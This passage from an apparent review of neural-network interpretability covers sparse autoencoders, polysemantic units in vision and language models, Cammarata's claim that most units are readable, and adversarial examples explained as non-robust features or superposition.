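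5. It adjusts e, c, d and b slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process with other records.

The loss contains no labels or names, but the pentagon shows why minimising it can still find the right directions. When only feature 2 is present, the activations are (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder whose directions were the two units would reconstruct them exactly with strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, which add up to 1.26. An autoencoder that had learned the direction of feature 2 would also reconstruct them exactly, but with a single strength of 1. The second has a lower loss because its total strength is smaller.

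The comparison assumes that all directions have length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. A common solution is to multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

The same penalty can also merge features that should be separate. If features 2 and 3 of the pentagon usually appeared together, the autoencoder could learn a single polysemantic feature whose direction lies halfway between them, and represent the pair with a strength of 1.62 instead of a total of 2.

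### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers that the earlier researchers had studied unit by unit. For each layer, Gorton trained on five billion lists of activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. In the later layers, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were units in the part of the layer it covered.

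The curve detectors in mixed3b were a good test because researchers already knew a lot about them. Each unit prefers curves of one orientation, but some orientations had no matching unit. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some autoencoder features closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs, because researchers already knew which orientations were missing and the test could have shown that the new features didn't respond to them.

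Other features explained units that had been hard to describe. Earlier researchers had failed to categorise unit 44 of the second layer, which the autoencoder divided into features for brightness changes in various directions, colour contrasts, and stripes. A unit in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side turned out to combine a general boundary feature with one specific to fur.

Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the feature that responded to both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that how mixed the unit appears depends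 on the researcher's choice of λ.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a count, so the work doesn't show what share of InceptionV1's unreadable units an autoencoder would explain. In mixed3a and mixed3b, the main experiments covered only one branch of each layer. Later tests on all of mixed3b suggested that many features spread across branches, so the single-branch autoencoders must have missed some. The features Gorton describes also come from layers well before mixed4e, which contains the cat-and-car unit.

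### Comparing units with learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people understand learned directions better than units. They took 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and compared each unit with a learned direction. To find that direction, they recorded the whole layer's activations for the 300 photographs that activated the unit most strongly. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths, to rewrite these activations as sums of ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder partly because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative parts, which activations after ReLU can never have.

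Participants did the two-photograph task for either units or directions. In the later experiments, the weak examples came from the same categories as the strong ones, or from related categories, so that participants couldn't rule out an answer from the weak examples alone. In all, 392 people completed the experiments successfully.

| Network and version of the task | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
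| ResNet-50, original | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

With matched categories, learned directions reduced errors by about 37 per cent for ResNet-50 and 19 per cent for VGG16. Scores for learned directions rose with layer depth, while scores for units showed no significant trend. The researchers estimated that class scores depended on the directions about as much as on the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG16, so the improvement didn't come from choosing directions that the network ignores.

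This is the best evidence from human participants that mixing makes units harder to understand, but the comparison favours the directions in one respect. The test of each unit covered everything that excited it, while the researchers could choose the most frequent of ten directions and leave out the other nine. People may understand the main part of a mixed unit and find the rest as obscure as before. Colin and colleagues also looked through the trials and judged that matching the categories had only partly removed the shortcut.

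The choice between units and directions also affects which network seems easier to understand. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly on units, but ResNet-50 did better on learned directions. Its directions were also spread over more units. Their average alignment was 0.40, compared with 0.45 for VGG16, on a scale where 1 means that a direction coincides with a single unit. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50.

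### Splitting one unit at a time

Other methods start from a single unit and trace what drives it. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume that each meaning of a polysemantic unit uses different units in the previous layer. For each of the 100 images that most excite a unit, they calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed by multiplying its activation by the effect a small change in it would have on the unit being studied. They then group images with similar contributions. The images for one ResNet-50 unit separated into lipstick and boars. Those for another separated into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings.

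Images within PURE's groups were more alike than those in groups formed from the layer's own activations, which reflect everything in the photograph, including aeroplanes or boats that have nothing to do with the unit. Similarity was measured with CLIP, and no people rated the groups. In the main experiments the researchers always set the number of groups to two, so even a unit with a single meaning was split.

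A single nameable feature can also activate a unit through different earlier units. InceptionV1 uses different earlier units for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, so a method like PURE might split a dog-head unit that people can already name. For the cat-and-car unit, if the same earlier units drove its response to both cats and cars, that would suggest it responds to a shape they share rather than to two unrelated features.

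*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unit with several subunits that add up to it exactly, whereas PURE sorts images and leaves the unit unchanged. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 for snouts, 2 for windscreens and 1 for brightness, and that snouts drive its response in some of its top images and windscreens in the others. DUNE could give one subunit the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, and the other 0, 2 and 0.5. These add up to the original weights, so the sum of the subunits always equals the unit's value before any activation function such as ReLU, and the network's outputs stay the same. DUNE finds the number of groups from the data instead of always using two.

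Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layer of DINOv2. Most of the autoencoders replaced the layer's 768 units with 6,144 features. The table gives some of their results. Coherence measures how similar a feature's top images are in the model's internal representation. Prediction measures how well a single concept predicts the feature's activations across all the test images. Accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when given the reconstructed activations.

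| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE's scores suggest that many of DINOv2's units can be divided into more coherent parts without changing what the network computes. But a group of images can be coherent in DINOv2's representation without having a feature that people can name. The prediction score, which is closer to a test of naming, more than tripled to 34, but this still leaves most of the activity unexplained. DUNE also handles each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same concept. Some subunits have negative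 activations, which makes them harder to interpret.

### Dependence on the chosen dictionary

In the same comparison, coherence depended heavily on the set of directions the autoencoder learned, called its dictionary. For the same layer of the same network, coherence ranged from 19.3 to 56.9 across the types of autoencoder in the table, and two types scored below the original units. Someone who had tried only the basic version could have concluded that DINOv2's features were even less coherent than its units.

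Training the same type of autoencoder twice can also produce different features. Bağcı and colleagues matched the directions from repeated runs and found an average similarity of 86.9 per cent for the archetypal autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues designed in 2025 to be stable. The average was lower for the other autoencoders. DUNE reached 91.7 per cent. A feature that appears in only some runs may result from the autoencoder's training and not be something the network uses.

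*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores failed to separate trained language models from random ones. The result may not hold for vision models, but it shows why a readable feature is not enough to prove that the network learned it.

### Mixed units without superposition

Units can be polysemantic even in a layer that has room for all its features. Suppose a layer with two units stores two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but the first unit responds equally to both. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the rotated version of AlexNet, where rotation left most of the concepts without a detector even though it cannot add features to a layer.

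Ordinary training might produce the same effect. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. They suspect that it helps the network rotate its directions away from the units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also cites research from 2024 in which neurons became polysemantic incidentally, and distinguishes this from superposition, which concerns a whole layer. A direction spread over many units, like those Colin and colleagues found in ResNet-50, is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

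If units are hard to read because a layer has too few of them for its features, adding units should help, as it did in AlexNet up to a point. If the feature directions are instead rotated relative to the units, more units may not help, but a method that finds the right directions could. Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

### Directions that people still can't describe

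Results so far fall short of the strongest version of this view, which is that almost every feature will be nameable once researchers find the right directions. Participants chose the wrong photograph in 15 per cent of trials with ResNet-50's learned directions and 18.5 per cent with VGG16's. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in only about 70 and 63 per cent of trials respectively. In the 2026 pointing and describing tests, people also located or described some autoencoder features poorly.

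A defender of the view can reply that a better dictionary would separate these features too. This may be true of some, since autoencoders do leave some features mixed, as in Gorton's double curve. But a defender could say the same after every failure, so the reply needs evidence other than the dictionary, such as a gap in a known family of detectors or separate groups of earlier units driving the response. Without such evidence, an unreadable direction could equally be a mixture of features or a single pattern that nobody can describe.

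## The view that unreadable units are faults of training

Researchers need sparse autoencoders only if a network's own units are too mixed to read. Cammarata now thinks most units are readable as they stand. In an October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he blames InceptionV1's unreadable units on its architecture rather than on superposition. He also says weak tools made its later layers look even less readable than they were. If he is right, engineers can prevent most unreadable units by building networks better.

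### A retrained InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest to understand. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret only an estimated 5 per cent of its units, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone). Cammarata has since retrained the network with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units are now easy to interpret, and that the other layers are broadly readable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable.

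雷峰网 gives ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network with several features taken from transformers, as an example of the modern designs that reached 99 per cent. As in other residual networks, each block adds its output to a running total, so information can get past a block unchanged. InceptionV1 has no such bypass, so each layer has to pass on whatever later layers will need as well as compute anything new. This may be what Cammarata means when he says that the later layers overflowed. But ConvNeXt also has larger filters, a different kind of normalisation and a smoother function in place of ReLU. Size and data stayed the same, so neither can explain the improvement. Finding out which architectural change does requires retraining the network with one change at a time.

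Cammarata's own team judged the units, using a new kind of feature visualisation. They tuned the search constraints so that the synthetic image activates the network along the same path as real photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues had found ordinary feature visualisations fail to do. The team also looked for whatever lowers a unit's value most. In a layer with ReLU, they would have to measure this before applying ReLU. By 雷峰网's account, they found a fairly clear explanation for nearly every unit in the last layer. Finding an explanation that satisfies the team is an easier standard than having strangers predict how a unit will respond to new photographs, and researchers who expect units to make sense will probably meet it more often.

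The new tools also made the original InceptionV1 much easier to read, so part of the rise from 5 to 99 per cent must come from the tools rather than the architecture. The tools can't explain all of it, because Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. To measure the effect of the architecture alone, researchers would have to judge both networks with the same tools and the same standard.

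The idea that training conditions affect readability is older than the essay, as Bau and colleagues measured the effects of depth, width, dropout and batch normalisation in 2017. Some of the older results fit Cammarata's view poorly. Batch normalisation also helps deep networks learn, but networks trained with it had detectors for fewer concepts. Godfrey and colleagues found fewer interpretable units in ConvNeXt than in a standard ResNet-50. Both studies used a fixed list of labels, so they may have missed readable units whose patterns weren't on the list. Even so, they make it doubtful that every change that improves learning also makes units more readable.

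### How a unit's range can come to look arbitrary

Even in his improved networks, Cammarata does not expect every unit to respond to only one thing. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one pattern, extends to similar ones during training, and then extends from those to others. In an example from a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". In an example from vision, a unit that started with yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli.

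ReLU is one reason to expect this kind of growth. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, y + 0.2r − 0.5), where y measures how yellow an object is and r how round it is. A yellow ball, with y = 1 and r = 1, gives 0.7. Broccoli is round but not yellow, so its sum is −0.3 and the output is zero. Photographs of broccoli then have no influence on the unit's weights, because a small change in the weights would leave the output at zero. If a stronger response to yellow balls would reduce the network's error, training raises both weights and the constant, say by 0.2 each. The unit now computes max(0, 1.2y + 0.4r − 0.3), so broccoli gives 0.1 and can affect the weights too. Training on yellow balls has made the unit respond to broccoli, although broccoli has little in common with rapeseed flowers in colour or shape, the two features the unit measures.

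Someone who looks at the unit only after training would find flowers and broccoli among the photographs that activate it, and might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. With copies of the network saved during training, researchers can check whether each new pattern resembled an earlier one. Cammarata did this for the least readable units he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they had spread into reasonable neighbouring patterns.

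The danger is that people can find a plausible route between almost any two things. Suppose that every category has twenty neighbours that resemble it in colour, shape or typical surroundings. Three steps then give 8,000 routes, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how several methods for explaining networks produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a definite alternative. For recursive generalization, researchers could predict a unit's next extension before looking at the next saved copy of the network, or check whether people can find equally convincing routes between randomly chosen categories.

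A unit may develop in an orderly way and still have no usable name. The list "Rapeseed, other yellow things, balls, dogs in fields and broccoli" describes a unit's path, and a person would need all of it to predict what the unit responds to. Cammarata calls a network *clean* if its structure is coherent and open to inspection, even if some units do more than one job. His account could so be correct for many units that people still can't name.

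### Coarser categories in smaller networks

If superposition were the main cause of mixing, a network with too few units should combine unrelated features in single units. Cammarata says that the units in his smaller networks instead covered broader categories. In a small network, one unit responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one separate units respond to particular kinds.

For a more extreme test, he cut layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All the information the later layers use has to pass through these ten units. According to 雷峰网, all ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to round shapes.

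This is evidence against the idea that any shortage of units leads to arbitrary mixing. It is weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, because their small networks overlapped only rare features, while curves and round shapes appear in almost every photograph. A similar cut in a late layer, where features such as particular animals and vehicles are much rarer, would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

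The two accounts also differ on which things should share a unit. Superposition suits things that rarely appear in the same photograph, whereas a coarse category joins things that look alike, whether or not they appear together. Taxis and buses, for example, look fairly similar and often appear together, so they are more likely to share a unit through a coarse category than through superposition. Researchers could count how often things that share a unit appear in the same photograph, and compare the result with chance.

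Cammarata also found that sparse-autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original units, and 雷峰网 concludes that the separated features are probably artefacts of the autoencoder. This conclusion is too strong for at least one case, the missing curve detectors that Gorton confirmed with artificial curves.

### The car circuit

Cammarata has also reinterpreted two examples that he helped make famous. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that many units seem mysterious at first but usually turn out to have a simple explanation, except for polysemantic units such as the cat-and-car unit. Cammarata's team now reports that this unit also responds to flames and to the V-shaped water jets of fireboats, and that round shapes such as balls and wheels inhibit it. Because flames and water jets are neither cats nor cars, they are better evidence that the unit detects V shapes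 than more photographs of pointed faces would be.

The other example is the circuit in which a car detector in mixed4c passes its signal to units that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal across unrelated units so a later layer could recover it from their combined activity. Cammarata now says that no later unit in InceptionV1 recovers the signal this way. If so, the circuit lacks an essential part of superposition, regardless of what the supposed dog units detect.

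His team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and test the effects of cutting connections. They concluded that the dog units respond to symmetrical-looking objects that face the camera, including the fronts of cars and the faces of dogs. These units then send signals to some units that help classify cars and others that help classify dogs. The team blames the earlier mistake on activation maximisation, which tended to produce pictures of dogs because ImageNet contains many more dogs than cars, so the network has many more dog features.

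If the new description is right, other symmetrical objects seen from the front, such as an aeroplane or an armchair, should activate the units, and dogs seen from the side should activate them less. Anyone can check these predictions, and the claim that no later unit uses the combination, because the weights of InceptionV1 are public.

Cammarata says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one with the right structure. Losing it weakens the case for superposition in InceptionV1, but doesn't show that other networks lack mixed units. For example, the ResNet-50 unit that Dreyer and colleagues reported, which responds to both lipstick and boars, still needs an explanation.

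### Related evidence from language models

Cammarata makes the same argument about language models. Units in many of these models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable in an older model.

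Counting poles instead of units raises the figure, because a unit that responded to ships when positive and to recipes when negative would count as two poles with one main function each. If the two poles of a unit were independent, about 81 per cent of units would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still be unrelated.

The figures also depend on how much weight a researcher gives to weak activations. One unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. It responds to one thing if only the strong activations count, and to several related things if the weak ones count too. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that the figures also depend on what a researcher regards as one thing. The treatment of weak activations affects figures for vision models too. A researcher who counted only strong activations would probably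 classify ResNet-50's snow-and-dogs unit as readable.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, using a different model. This model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Agents then wrote a description of each unit they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the unit would respond to a passage of text. Its predictions were 95 per cent accurate when the alternative was random text. The agents also performed activation maximisation with text, writing passages that excited units more than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

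These tests are stricter than asking whether a unit seems to make sense, but random text is an easy comparison because even a description as vague as "science" could distinguish a chemistry unit's passages from most other text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a unit adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They did the research in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Part 2* (2026), they report that selected units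 detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The "John" unit suggests that researchers could also study unreadable units in vision models by finding out how later layers use each unit's response. A group of photographs may look unrelated until researchers know this, and they can't learn it from a unit's nine top natural images.

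Several researchers have objected to the claims about language models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and suggests trying the descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

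inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open language models to see how many units each one needs per token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one permanently active expert out of their count. With that expert included, their model kept about 18 per cent of its active units, not 8.

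A prediction that depends on 286,000 units is hard to explain even if every unit has a name. But the result does not show that the individual units are harder to name. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

Researchers also disagree about superposition in language models. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still took polysemantic units and superposition as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in a transformer's running total but not in the units inside its blocks. This is partly because the total has a greater need for compression, and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

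### Why people found newer vision models no easier to understand

Cammarata expects better networks to be easier to interpret, but experiments with human participants have not found this. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did no better with ConvNeXt-B than with InceptionV1. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, four foundation models scored below an ordinary classifier of the same size.

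Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict with Colin and colleagues. Their foundation models learned without category labels, which InceptionV1 had, and such labels may encourage units that match familiar objects. Model size is a less likely explanation, since Cammarata reports readable units across a 300-fold range of sizes.

The studies also examined different units. Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100 per cent applies to the last layer, which feeds directly into the class scores. In the original InceptionV1, this layer has 1,024 channels for 1,000 classes, so a well-trained network could have a separate channel for nearly every class. Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random, and Colin and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features. In ConvNeXt, a unit can be either a value inside a block or a value in the running total, and Godfrey and colleagues counted interpretable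 units in the running total. If Linsefors's argument about transformers also holds for ConvNeXt, the units inside its blocks could be much easier to read than that count suggests.

The most important difference may be who judged the units. Participants in the experiments saw a few images and answered quickly, while Cammarata's team could study what excites and inhibits a unit, how it developed during training and what later layers do with it. For example, a V shape is hard to spot in nine photographs of cats and cars, but easier once the examples include flames and fireboats. This freedom also makes it easier for the team to settle on a description that sounds right but is wrong. Researchers could guard against this by giving the team's descriptions to new participants and asking them to choose between photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range. If the descriptions are as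 good as Cammarata believes, participants should do well even on units picked at random from every layer.

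## The view that networks use real patterns humans have no words for

Some units may be hard to describe because they respond to patterns in photographs that people don't notice. Training rewards the use of any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. If photographs contain many predictive patterns and people rely on only some of them, a network that uses the rest will have features nobody can name. Those features would be a valid way of organising visual information, though different from the human way.

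The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that networks misclassify although people see no relevant difference. In the best-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports that an image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training photographs, and even gets the same wrong label from them. This counts against researchers' first explanation, that networks made such errors because they had fitted random noise in their training data, since separate networks are unlikely to have fitted the same noise.

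### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint alterations carry real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

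E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

where E is the average over all images x. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robustly useful if it still meets this standard under attack:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Here δ is the most damaging change an attacker can make within a fixed limit, which is usually set low enough that people don't notice the change. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second.

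Suppose that cats have the label y = +1 and dogs y = −1, and that a measurement of ear shape equals 2y plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.89. If an attacker can change any measurement by at most 0.04, its usefulness under attack is still 0.88. Suppose also that each of 10,000 pixels equals 0.02y plus independent random variation of the same size. A single pixel is a very weak cue, but the sum of all of them is 200y with a standard deviation of 100, which is as useful as the ear measurement. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400, and its usefulness drops to −0.89, so it now points to the wrong class. On unaltered photographs, the ear measurement and the pixel sum each give the right answer about 98 per cent of the time, so ordinary training does not favour the ear.

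Ilyas and colleagues also analysed data that form two bell-shaped clusters. The best classifier measures a change relative to the normal variation in that direction, whereas the attacker's limit measures size the same way in every direction. They proved that this mismatch causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, blends the two measures and makes the classifier less sensitive in some directions that help with ordinary images. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people chose how to define a small change.

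### Training on labels that look wrong

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and altered the pixels slightly until the network chose that class.
3. They gave the altered image the target label, so an image that anyone would recognise as a dog might have the label "cat".
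4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They picked the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as giving every dog the label "cat". The table shows accuracy on unaltered test photographs from two collections.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
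| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10 per cent. The 43.7 per cent is more impressive than that comparison suggests, because under the fixed rule the visible content predicts the wrong label throughout training. A network that relied on it would call every dog a cat and get every test photograph wrong. The new network must therefore have learned something from the alterations that was true of ordinary dogs and cats.

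A companion experiment used a search much like activation maximisation. Starting from an unrelated photograph, the researchers adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activations in a network's last hidden layer as a chosen training photograph did. When they used an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting images classified accurately and resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network, the images tended to look like the unrelated starting photographs. New networks trained on these images still classified accurately but had almost no resistance to attack. An image can therefore match a photograph of a dog in nearly everything that reaches the final classification step and still look to people like something else.

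### Leaked knowledge and mixed features

The online journal *Distill* published replies from several research groups in 2019. According to Buckner, even the sceptics largely reproduced the results but disagreed about the interpretation. Eric Wallace argued that the new network had learned from the first network and not from the images, because the odd labels were the answers of the first network, which had trained on correct labels. Researchers call this kind of transfer distillation. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge, because people still saw the original class in every image.

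Other results make it unlikely that the new network merely copied one network's quirks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. One would expect this if different networks pick up similar fragile patterns from the same kind of photograph.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features. Goh measured this effect and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where visible features lead to wrong answers.

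In a separate reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) described two ways such features can arise. An ensemble combines many weak cues into a useful one, like the sum of 10,000 pixels. A containment mixes a useful, robust cue with a useless, fragile one. Suppose a cue *a* always equals the label *y*, while *b* is meaningless speckle that an attacker can set to −3*y*. The feature (*a* + *b*)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.71, which falls to −1.41 under attack, but it contains no hidden pattern, because *a* alone would be more useful. Ilyas and colleagues answered that containments can't explain their results, because an attack on one would change only the useless part, and training on that part would not help a network classify new photographs.

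Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks. A new network trained on them also could not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples are therefore simply errors, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not explain all of them.

### Poor transfer to other kinds of training

A pattern that helps with one task may be useless for others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined how useful non-robust features are to networks that learn without labels. It considered contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different versions of the same photograph; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models. Robust features and natural image features transferred well between these kinds of training, but non-robust features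 transferred poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", cues that help only under one kind of training.

This is good evidence against treating the patterns as general building blocks of vision, but weaker evidence that they aren't real. When a network fills in missing patches, a faint pattern makes little difference to how well the result matches the photograph, even if it reliably identifies the object. Contrastive learning usually crops and recolours the photographs, which could destroy faint patterns before the network can learn them.

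Freiesleben draws a more favourable conclusion from transfer learning, the common practice of adapting part of a trained network to a new task. This works well even with little new data, which it wouldn't if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first dataset. But the reused part contains both robust and non-robust features, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the robust ones may account for most of the success.

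Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on robust features without labels remained easy to attack. This counts against the simplest reading of the 2019 paper, which is that removing the fragile features from the data removes the vulnerability.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that may not need unfamiliar patterns. If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, activating one feature slightly raises the readings of others. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the cat feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each by 0.05. The cat reading then rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5, although nothing resembling a cat has appeared. The alteration looks like noise because it combines many features that have nothing in common except their overlap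 with the target feature.

They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units. As the features were made rarer, superposition increased and the networks became easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

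The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 and found that the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of the network. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128.

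Their account also reinterprets the experiment with wrong labels. The alterations would teach the new network something because they contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", each of which could in principle detect something as ordinary as fur. However, the new network could presumably use the alterations only if it combined its features in a similar way to the first.

The ResNet-18 results can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict that robust networks suit sparse autoencoders better. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training should make a network drop fragile features. With fewer features to store, the network would need less superposition, and its activations would be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes. Their Goodfire colleague Cammarata has since rejected superposition as the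 explanation for InceptionV1's mixed units.

### From faint noise to unreadable units

The 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues concern patterns too faint for people to notice, whereas an unreadable feature visualisation usually shows a pattern at full strength, which people can see clearly but can't describe. Ilyas and colleagues also treated features as functions of the whole image and did not examine what single units respond to. Their experiments show that networks can classify photographs using patterns that people don't use, but not that a particular unreadable unit responds to such a pattern.

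Adversarial training provides an indirect link between accuracy and features that are hard to interpret. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work in which networks trained this way became markedly more interpretable, with units that correspond to concepts people understand. The same training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. If it works by removing fragile features, those features made the units harder to interpret but improved accuracy. This fits the suggestion by Colin and colleagues that part of foundation models' performance comes from features that make little sense to people. Superposition could also explain both changes, since a network that stores fewer features has cleaner units and less capacity.

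Ilyas and colleagues argue that the priors added to feature visualisation to make explanations readable hide features that are predictive and, for the network, meaningful. If so, a readable picture might omit most of what drives a unit, and an unreadable one might show only part of it, in distorted form.

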